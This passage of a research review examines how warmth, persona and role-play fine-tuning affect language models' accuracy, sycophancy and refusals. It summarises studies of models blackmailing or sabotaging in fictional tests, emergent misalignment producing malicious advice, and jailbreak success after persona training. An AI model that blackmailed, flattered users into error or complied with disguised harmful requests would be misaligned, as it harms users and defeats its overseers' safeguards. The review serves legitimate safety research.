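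The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

In a third set of examples, the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave careful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. This set had only 3 million tokens, compared with about 30 million, and it lowered the rate to about 1%. Most of the reduction came from the quality of the replies. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

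Conversations about other people's dilemmas are much closer to companion chat than blackmail is, so their broad effects are encouraging. But the researchers measured what the model did when it had an incentive to misbehave, and did not check whether its factual answers became more or less accurate. A company could use this method to build a companion that has good character but still gives the wrong dose for a medicine.

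One smaller result is relevant to companions that run on a general assistant. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that a different name disconnects the model from the character it learned in safety training. Customised companions, such as Theodore, the partner of the woman in Massachusetts, also go by other names. Whether this affects ordinary companion conversations is unknown, and Sonnet 4 is no longer a current model, but a developer could easily test for the effect.

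Kutasov and colleagues also show that character training can appear more effective than it is. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

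Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some kinds of training data produced broad improvement and others only narrow improvement. Lindsey reported these problems seven months after those results, even though Anthropic had been using the better methods in its products. A character trained in one kind of conversation may therefore not hold in another.

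Advice to individuals also depends on method. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human replies to 1,280 personal situations that people had posted on Reddit. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave supportive, reassuring replies at least 91% of the time, compared with 46% for humans, who otherwise often challenged the person or gave practical instructions. The models were in their default state, so a developer who adds warmth to a similar model starts with one that already reassures almost everybody.

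The obvious remedy is to train a model on the human replies, and the researchers tried it with Olmo-3-7B. The model's replies became as varied as people's, but many of them were bad:

- Where a person had offered a constructive challenge, 57 to 68% of the trained models' replies were harsh and cynical.
- Where a person had offered healthy support, 27 to 31% of the replies were "enabling", meaning comfort that bypassed the user's own judgment or accepted unsupported claims. The figure for the original model was 12.5%.
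- In a blinded comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each of these models above the original only about a quarter of the time.

The best of the 13 training methods taught the model to follow the human approach in its own words. The researchers had the model write its own advice, selected the replies whose approach was closest to the human one, and trained it on those. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the quality of the advice. A second group of 159 people expected this model's advice to be more helpful in the long run than the original model's, and liked it about as much at first reading. However, they also thought it was more likely to do harm.

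In both studies, the results of imitation depended on which replies the model copied. Olmo learned people's cynicism along with their candor from copying human replies. Copying plain examples of good conduct helped Claude only a little, while copying replies that explained their reasons removed most of its misconduct. Warmth fine-tuning is also imitation, so its losses may depend on how the warm replies were written as well as on warmth itself.

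Developers might also repair the damage afterward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods to correct ten specific faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, largely preserved general ability, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them on. The methods were not designed for companions, and it is not yet known whether a warm persona would stay warm after training against sycophancy.

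The table sets these results beside the Oxford team's.

| Trait | Method | Models | Direction of effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Imitation of rewritten replies | Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o | More factual errors in all five | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Loving | Constitution, preference training, self-written reflection | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA lower for Qwen, little changed for the others | Maiya and colleagues |
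| Candid ("flourishing") | Same as for loving | Same three | TruthfulQA lower for Qwen, possibly for Llama | Maiya and colleagues |
| Saboteur | Same as for loving | Same three | TruthfulQA much lower for all three, by design | Maiya and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | System prompt | 13 open models, up to 20 billion parameters | More agreement than other characters in nine models, but less than with no character in the same nine | Shah and colleagues |
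| 57 personal attributes | Persona prompt | Seven open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Answers shift, in patterns that differ by model | Zhou and colleagues |
| Ethical judgment | Imitation of advice that gives reasons | Claude Sonnet 4 | Much less misconduct in fictional tests; accuracy not measured | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Human advice style | Imitation of human replies | Olmo-3-7B | More varied advice, but more enabling and cynical | Kumar and colleagues |
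| Human advice approach | Selected model-written replies, then reinforcement learning | Olmo-3-7B | More expected long-term help, but more perceived harm | Kumar and colleagues |

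## Why a change of manner can change what a model says

The warm replies in the Oxford training set were meant to contain the same facts as the originals. If they did, nothing in them taught a model to agree that the Earth is flat, so that tendency must have come from something the model had already learned. Distribution shift doesn't easily explain why the warm Qwen-32b did so much worse with sad users than the cold one did, though it could explain a general loss of skill.

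There are three main possible explanations. The human writing that models learn from may pair warmth with a softening of the truth. Human raters may have rewarded agreeable answers during earlier training. Or a model may represent warmth and agreement in overlapping ways, so that training one also changes the other. All three could be true at once, because the first two describe where the link could come from and the third describes how a model could store it.

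### Softened truth in human writing

Ibrahim and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis. They drew it from research on white lies and politeness, which associates warmth with not contradicting people when doing so might threaten their self-respect.

If this is right, the link should exist even in a model whose answers no human has rated. It should also be strongest where people are most inclined to soften the truth. The Oxford results only partly fit this second prediction. Sadness widened the average gap between warm and original models, but expressions of closeness made no reliable difference, even though people also spare their friends' feelings.

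The remedy would be to train on examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists, but it is not yet known whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

### Raters who reward agreement

Preference training can also teach a model to agree with users, if raters often choose a pleasant reply over a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as a second possibility, citing a 2024 paper by Sharma and others, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*.

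Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that rewarding user satisfaction in training may favor maintaining rapport over correcting mistakes, because developers want a model to do both but give it little guidance on which matters more. This is a position paper and doesn't test the claim by training a model. Its more useful contribution is a rule for telling kindness from sycophancy. A reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply less truthful or less well reasoned. A companion that comforts a sad user and still says the Earth is round isn't sycophantic by this rule.

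If raters are the source, the link should appear or strengthen during preference training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the opposite in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish copies from many stages of training. When the researchers took an activation direction for sycophancy from early copies and added it to later ones, it had less effect on copies from after preference training than on those from before it. They could also extract a working direction after only 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

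This is evidence against the idea that raters create sycophancy from nothing. It is weaker evidence on whether raters strengthen sycophancy, because the experiment measured how easily the model could be pushed, not how often it flattered users unprompted. Other developers' raters may also have rewarded different things.

The Oxford experiment can't separate the two sources, because all five of its models had already been trained as assistants. Someone could instead apply the same warmth fine-tuning to OLMo-3 copies from before and after preference training. If both became equally inaccurate with sad users, preference training would not be necessary for the effect.

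### Persona vectors

The third explanation is geometric. Let *w* be the activation direction for warmth and *s* the direction for sycophancy, each scaled to length 1. If training moves a model's activations a distance *δ* along *w*, their position along *s* changes by

*δ* (*w* · *s*)

where *w* · *s* is the cosine of the angle between the directions. If they are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and sycophancy stays put. If the cosine is 0.3, moving 10 units toward warmth also moves the model 3 units toward sycophancy. The explanation therefore predicts that overlap in the original model will show which side effects to expect, and that blocking movement along *s* during training will prevent them.

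Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced a standard way to find such directions in 2025, and called the results persona vectors. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Write instructions that bring out a trait and instructions that suppress it, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
2. Have an AI judge score every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard replies that don't show what they should.
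3. Average the model's activations over all the words of each remaining reply, then over all the replies of each kind.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressed trait from the average for the trait.

The result at one layer of the model is

*v* = *h̄*<sub>with trait</sub> − *h̄*<sub>without trait</sub>

Researchers can use *v* to monitor or steer a model like any other activation direction, and can subtract it to suppress the trait.

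*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applied the method to emotional-support chatbots. For empathy, the researchers instructed Llama-3.2-3B to show "compassion and genuine care" in one version and detachment in the other. Both versions answered questions such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. They then scored users' own system prompts along the resulting vectors to forecast a chatbot's traits before anyone had talked to it. Users' expectations differed from the forecast on 11 of 15 traits, which shows that users were wrong only if the forecast was right. Seeing the forecast made users trust the system more but didn't change how they revised their prompts.

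According to later summaries of the 2025 work, fine-tuning can move a model along these vectors, and developers can use them to watch for unwanted changes and to filter training data. The paper also introduced preventative steering, in which developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. The model already shows the trait while the vector is present, so training is less likely to build it into the weights.

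Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured the method's downside. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its original training, and this training also made the model more likely to invent things. The table shows the model's accuracy on the new facts.

| Training | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| None | About 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
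| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the vector in use | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Both kinds of steering returned invention to its original level. Preventative steering left MMLU scores intact, but it lowered the share of new facts the model learned by 14 points, a loss that MMLU doesn't measure. When the model was trained on ordinary medical data, which doesn't encourage sycophancy, preventative steering reduced sycophancy to about zero and barely changed MMLU scores. This is encouraging for companion developers, although the training data wasn't warm.

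A later audit was less favorable to preventative steering. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on data designed to produce sycophancy or invention. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait 89 to 100% of the time. With the strongest preventative steering, they still showed sycophancy 60%, 76% and 28% of the time, respectively, and all three showed invention at least 70% of the time. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of tests. Tang's team steered only one layer of each model, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

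The audit also found that steering one trait can change another more than the one it targets. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against invention lowered the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 72.3% to 4.4%, but invention only fell to 77.3%. Training on the invention data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the steering may mostly have reversed that. Each result comes from a single run. Still, these traits don't behave like independent sliders. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also rejects that metaphor, after finding that some pairs of steered traits interfere with each other.

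### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task unrelated to warmth can also change its behavior broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, such as suggesting a hitman to someone tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer, more capable GPT-4.1, so greater capability did not remove the problem.

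Control models trained on secure code showed no comparable misconduct. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Since the insecure code was identical with and without the request, the misconduct apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intent.

Base models, which have had pretraining but no assistant training, also became misaligned, so broad links between behaviors can exist without human raters. The exact rates of misalignment are uncertain because the researchers could test these models only on questions placed inside a program, where insecure code and misconduct are hard to tell apart.

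**OpenAI's persona features.** Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. They then looked for its cause inside GPT-4o:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large number of separate features, each with its own direction. This one had 2.1 million.
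2. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
3. They added each feature to the original model to see whether it caused misconduct, and subtracted the strongest ones from the misaligned models to see whether that stopped it.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten most powerful features.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several other features represent sarcasm. The researchers conclude that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened the ones who would give it.

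The feature also worked as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of the model's behavior still found no misconduct. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the damage.

### How far this applies to a kind companion

Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one behavior can change others it wasn't trained on. Warmth fine-tuning might work similarly, by strengthening a character who is kind and also hates to contradict people. But there are good reasons not to treat emergent misalignment as direct evidence of this.

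The most important difference is in the training data. Emergent misalignment comes from training on harmful answers, while warm rewrites are supposed to preserve the quality of good answers. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct advice, it did not become misaligned. The measured harm also differs. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly counted malicious or illegal suggestions, and the Oxford team's warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals.

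The features also separate misconduct from error. Adding the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual mistakes, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual mistakes. The sarcasm result is the most relevant of these to companions, since some users want a sarcastic manner. But a sarcastic speaker often says the opposite of what they mean, so false statements are part of that style in a way they are not part of a warm one.

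*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same documents did. The warm replies in the Oxford experiment were also model-written. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same pattern holds for benign traits. If it does, training on replies written by people might have narrower side effects.

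### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, offers a more general theory. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, the researchers ask what sort of character would give the reply it contains. In their theory, training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

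In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as a kind of evidence:

*P*(character | reply) ∝ *P*(reply | character) × *P*(character)

Suppose a model could be simulating a neutral assistant, an honest friend or an agreeable friend who never contradicts anyone. A warm reply is ten times as likely from either friend as from the neutral assistant. A warm correction of the user's mistake is ten times as likely from the honest friend as from either of the others. With invented starting probabilities, a single example has these effects:

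| Character | Before | After a warm reply | After a warm correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 90% | 47% | 62% |
| Honest friend | 5% | 26% | 34% |
| Agreeable friend | 5% | 26% | 3% |

Training on ordinary warm replies makes both friends more likely, since either could have written them, while training on warm corrections favors only the honest one. This would explain how accurate, kind training data could produce a model that agrees with mistakes, and why the content of the examples matters as much as their tone. It also fits the results of Shi and colleagues, whose adaptive models learned to respond firmly to users' mistakes and scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones.

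The theory accounts for the insecure-code controls, because writing flawed code on request is not a sign of malice. It also fits an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had been given no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. They consider the strict version above somewhat too strong because later training creates some new internal features. One of their counterexamples is troubling for companion companies. A model trained to maximize engagement might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would act as if it wanted to, and a review of any single persona would miss this.

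Others have found gaps as well:

- *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it fully explains the model's behavior.
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. On this view, the model has partly lost its range as well as changing roles.
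- *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay mainly about superintelligence, argues that reinforcement learning builds reasoning habits, such as generating and comparing several answers, that have little to do with character. The theory may therefore describe heavily trained reasoning models less well.

The theory is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. If warm models had stayed accurate, one could say that training had selected the character of an honest friend. To test the theory on companions, researchers would need to measure which characters a warm data set favors before training a model on it.

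### Which explanation has causal tests

Only the shared-direction explanation has strong causal tests behind it, and they concern harmful characters. These tests include OpenAI's experiments and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identified a small group of directions that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common and that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misconduct from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no harmful training raised misconduct to as much as 45.4%. Vetter and colleagues also used steering to raise and lower misconduct in four open models.

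The evidence that human writing and human raters link sycophancy to warmth is indirect. The early appearance of a sycophancy direction and the misaligned base models both suggest that much of the basis for these behaviors comes from pretraining, but neither result shows that pretraining ties sycophancy to warmth. A direct test would change the text or the ratings a model learns from, then apply the same warmth fine-tuning.

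A causal test of whether warmth and sycophancy share directions in a warm model would take far fewer resources. Someone could repeat the Oxford training on Qwen-32b with preventative steering against sycophancy, then remove the steering vector and ask the same questions while posing as a sad user. If the new model were as warm as the old one but kept most of its accuracy, movement toward sycophancy would explain the old model's loss of accuracy, and developers would have a partial remedy. If the new model were accurate but cold, warmth and sycophancy would be hard to separate by this method. If it were warm and still made the mistakes, that would suggest another cause, provided the steering had reduced sycophancy. No one appears to have published this experiment as of early December 2026.

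## Refusals and resistance to attack after persona training

The Oxford team's warm models made more factual errors than the originals but refused harmful requests about as often. Other researchers have found large drops in refusals in models trained to play fictional characters or trained on empathetic conversations. The size of the drop depends on the character, the model and how intensive the training is, and including refusals in the training data can make a model refuse more often than it did before persona training.

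### Plain requests and disguised ones

Researchers test a model's security by asking for something harmful, either outright or with a jailbreak, which disguises the request to get past the model's safeguards. They report either a refusal rate, where higher is better, or an attack success rate, where lower is better.

AdvBench, a common test of the plain kind, has 520 openly harmful instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to check their five models:

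| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, warm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32b | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Llama-8b | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Llama-70b | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5% | 52.1% |

The largest drop, 1.9 points for Llama-70b, is within the margin of error. Mistral-Small's refusal rate was bad before persona training and did not change.

Testing a model only on plain harmful requests reveals little about how it handles disguised ones. In *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the original Gemma-2-9B refused 98% of plain harmful requests but only 30% of disguised ones, so a developer who tested it only on plain requests would overestimate its security.

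### Models trained to play a character

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest experiment on role-play fine-tuning and refusals. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B for each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a public set of questions with answers in character. The average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, a drop of 23.7 percentage points (the paper reports the relative decline, 24.05%). The original model failed to refuse about 8 of the 520 requests, and the average character failed to refuse about 131.

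The model lost more refusals when it was trained to play more villainous characters. Zhao and colleagues looked closely at ten characters. The model refused only 23.5% of harmful requests when playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, and 44.7% when playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. It refused 88.9% as Stephen Hawking and 94.0% as a fictional Queen Catherine. Since the training procedure was the same for every character, the differences probably come from what the characters say and how they say it. This fits the persona selection account, in which training on a villain's lines makes the model more like someone who would help with a crime.

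The study covered only ten characters, and the researchers admit that their sorting of characters into good and bad was subjective. They also trained no control on the same questions with neutral answers, so some of the loss of safety may come from fine-tuning itself. Even the Hawking model refused less often than the original Llama, which refused 91 to 98% of requests depending on the test. Models playing likeable characters can also give harmful answers. In the paper's opening example, a model playing Po, the *Kung Fu Panda* hero in the paper's title, uses his playful manner to justify one.

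Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on the ten characters and tested all three models on disguised requests. The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of plain requests and five attack methods.

| Model | Plain, original | Plain, role-play | Disguised, original | Disguised, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 78.80% | 46.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 45.60% | 47.34% |
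| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 30.40% | 35.94% |

Llama, Qwen and Gemma all refused fewer plain requests after role-play training. Llama also became much less resistant to disguised requests, while Qwen and Gemma became slightly more resistant. Qwen's gain of less than 2 points could easily be chance, since the attacks used only 450 prompts in total. The researchers' explanation for the gains is that some of the attacks work only on a model with certain technical skills, which role-play training seems to have weakened. If so, the two models resisted more attacks because they got worse at following complicated instructions, not because they got better at recognizing harm, and a later model that kept those skills would lose the protection.

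*Too Good to be Bad*, a 2025 paper on role-playing, found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains or morally ambiguous characters. A company that sells fictional characters therefore has a commercial reason to accept weaker safeguards, unless it can train models to be both safe and convincing in these roles.

### Keeping refusals during role-play training

Zhao and colleagues propose a method called SaRFT (safety-aware role-play fine-tuning). It looks for the training examples most likely to weaken refusals and limits how much the model changes on those examples.

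To find them, SaRFT runs the original model under two system prompts. One describes the character. The other gives the same description and adds instructions to behave badly. For a message *x* and an in-character reply *y*, the method calculates two scores:

*s*<sub>role</sub> = log [ *P*<sub>role</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>original</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

*s*<sub>unsafe</sub> = log [ *P*<sub>unsafe</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>original</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

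Each *P* is the probability of the reply given the character prompt, the bad-behavior prompt or no prompt. SaRFT flags an example as harmful if *s*<sub>unsafe</sub> is greater than *s*<sub>role</sub>. Because both scores divide by the same quantity, this happens when the bad-behavior prompt makes the reply more probable than the character prompt does.

The method then trains on all the examples, but with an added penalty:

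*L* = *L*<sub>imitation</sub> + λ *L*<sub>KL</sub>

*L*<sub>imitation</sub> is the usual quantity that supervised fine-tuning reduces. *L*<sub>KL</sub> covers only the flagged examples. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and it adds up

*P*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) log [ *P*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>original</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

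over those examples. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn a character's voice from a flagged reply, but it pays a price for moving far from its original behavior.

SaRFT flagged about 40% of the examples for Freddy Krueger and Gaston as harmful, along with 27% for Queen Catherine and 20% for Hawking. The label is imprecise, since few of Hawking's lines are likely to be dangerous. Most of the flagged Hawking replies showed little of his character.

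The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over the ten characters. The role-play score measures how closely the wording matches reference answers.

| Method | Plain requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 95.1% | 78.8% | 21.5 |
| Ordinary role-play fine-tuning | 73.0% | 46.1% | 26.6 |
| Same penalty, random examples | 82.9% | 46.4% | 25.6 |
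| SaRFT | 87.1% | 62.5% | 26.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning plus ROSE | 94.5% | 72.2% | 23.7 |

SaRFT restored about two-thirds of the lost refusals on plain requests and half of those on disguised ones, with no loss of role-play quality. It also brought refusals of plain requests back to 92.0% for Qwen and 95.2% for Gemma. The researchers report that SaRFT lost only about 1% of the original safety when used with LoRA, which changes less of the model.

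In the row for random examples, the penalty produced about 70% of the recovery on plain requests but almost none on disguised requests, so the choice of examples mattered much more for disguised requests. With examples picked by two existing selection methods, the same penalty raised refusals of disguised requests to 58.4% and 59.1%, not far below SaRFT's 62.5%. A developer who picked examples at random and tested only plain requests would miss how much the selection matters.

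The recovery is incomplete, as the SaRFT version of Llama still failed to refuse 12.9% of plain requests, compared with 4.9% for the original. ROSE, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, preserved refusals better but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play. All three models date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters.

### Models trained to be empathetic

Training a model to play a villain is an obvious risk to its refusals, and Cheung and Yang asked whether training it to be kind also weakens them. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on several sets of conversations, then gave them 300 harmful requests. They call the result "jailbreak success", but the requests are plain instructions, so the test is closer to AdvBench than to one that uses disguised attacks. A second test of 265 prompts includes 165 disguised ones.

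Training on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a standard set of emotional conversations, raised the attack success rate in three of the four models: from 40% to 75% in Qwen, from 60% to 88% in Mistral and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3. In Llama the rate fell from 94% to 90%, but Llama had almost no safeguards before this training. The researchers acknowledge that this version of Llama had minimal safety training. The Oxford team's version, which had been through assistant training, refused 98% of AdvBench prompts.

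They then rewrote ShareGPT conversations using the Oxford team's warmth instructions. The results were mixed this time, as the second row of the table shows. The figures are attack success rates on the 300 plain requests.

| Training data | SmolLM3 | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Warm replies, Oxford recipe | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
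| Disagreeable users, original replies | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

The Oxford recipe raised attack success in SmolLM3 and Qwen and lowered it in Llama and Mistral. With 300 requests, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 8 points, so the rise in SmolLM3 is clear and the one in Qwen is borderline. Llama and Mistral had refused least often before persona training. One likely reason they improved is that the recipe deliberately includes conversations in which the chatbot refuses. Those examples could teach a permissive model to refuse more, even while the warm tone makes a stricter one refuse less.

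### Disagreeable users and calming replies

Cheung and Yang's remedy changes the user's side of the training conversations as well. In ordinary warm data, the user is friendly and the assistant goes along with the request, so a model could learn that being warm means complying. In the remedy, GPT-4o rewrites the user's messages to be blunt, skeptical and hard to please, then rewrites the replies to stay warm and calm under that pressure. The researchers chose this trait, low agreeableness, after training Llama on conversations high or low in each of five personality traits. Of the ten resulting versions, the one trained on low agreeableness had the lowest attack success.

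The remedy lowered attack success in all four models compared with the Oxford recipe. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the improvement in Llama was statistically significant. Attack success in SmolLM3 and Qwen was still slightly higher than in the original models. The remedy therefore reduces the damage from warmth training but doesn't reliably make a model safer than it was before that training.

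The third row of the table complicates the researchers' claim that the problem lies in the data and not in empathy itself. Disagreeable user messages with the original replies gave the best result in three models, but those models became little or no warmer. Making the replies warm and calming then raised attack success again in the same three models, most of all in SmolLM3 (from 18.0% to 42.3%), so warmth still seems to have made them easier to attack.

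The researchers also say their method needs no safety labels. But when they have GPT-4o rewrite replies, they instruct it to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid agreeing with unsafe ones. Some of the benefit could come from that instruction.

The third experiment, on 1,000 mental-health conversations, is the most relevant to companions. Warm rewriting raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 51% to 74%, and the remedy lowered it only to 66%. For SmolLM3, the rate fell from 39% to 25% with warm rewriting and to 8% with the remedy. The rate for the same original Qwen was 40% in the earlier experiments. This 11-point difference is unexplained, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing results across the three experiments.

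Cheung and Yang looked for a cause in the models' internal states, using activation directions like those described in the last section. They found a direction for warmth by comparing emotional-support conversations with neutral ones, and a direction for compliance by comparing harmful requests that the original Llama answered with ones it refused. If the two directions overlap, training a model to be warmer should also make it more compliant.

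| Average overlap (cosine, ignoring sign) | SmolLM3 | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.049 | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 |
| Oxford recipe | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Remedy | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 |

The remedy produced less overlap than the Oxford recipe in three of the four models, as the researchers predicted, but the differences are tiny. A bigger problem is that the Oxford recipe reduced the overlap in SmolLM3 and Qwen while making both models easier to misuse. The compliance direction depends on which requests Llama refused, and the other models may have refused different ones. The researchers describe the probe as exploratory, and it is weak evidence for their explanation.

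A program counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". A warm model might decline a request in gentler words that are not on the list, and the program would count that attack as successful. It would also count a reply that apologized and then helped as a refusal.

Almost all the tests used a single message. In a small trial of longer conversations, 3 of 50 multi-turn attacks (6%) succeeded against the warm model and 1 of 50 (2%) against the model with the remedy. In the one example the paper prints, the model with the remedy avoided giving harmful help by repeating much the same general description at every turn, which is safe but would be useless in a companion.

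### Why the Oxford models kept refusing

Both teams trained models on warm rewrites of ShareGPT conversations and tested them on plain harmful requests, but only the non-Oxford team found that its models refused less often. The most likely reason is that the Oxford training was much gentler.

| | Oxford | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | Up to 5 |
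| Models | 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Scoring of refusals | AI judge | List of refusal phrases |

Cheung and Yang's learning rate was 20 times higher. *DataRx* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, found that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 greatly increased the loss of safety in all three models, on most tasks. The higher rate also usually made the models better at the training task, so a developer who tunes only for a convincing persona may well choose the more dangerous rate.

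A low learning rate doesn't protect every model. In the same study, a Mistral model with weak initial safeguards lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. Zhao and colleagues also found that their characters refused less often after training at a rate of 0.00001, the same as Oxford's, but they adjusted every weight in the model instead of using LoRA. They used a rate ten times higher for their LoRA runs, so the same rate does not mean equally heavy training in both methods.

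Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when it doesn't train warmth or role-play. In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless, general-purpose instructions made both more willing to help with harmful requests. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage safeguards. Filtering the training data for harmful content can't prevent this, because the examples are harmless. One proposed cause, in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), is that the changes that make a model better at a new task partly overlap with those that make it less safe.

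Part of the loss after persona training probably comes from fine-tuning in general. The different results for the Freddy Krueger and Stephen Hawking personas show that the persona matters too. Separating the two effects for warmth would require training a tone-neutral control at both teams' learning rates and testing it on plain and disguised requests.

### The choice of training objective

The training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce or increase, may also affect how much security a model loses. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same harmless material, such as math problems and legal questions. None of this material was meant to create a persona. The researchers tested their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five kinds of disguised request.

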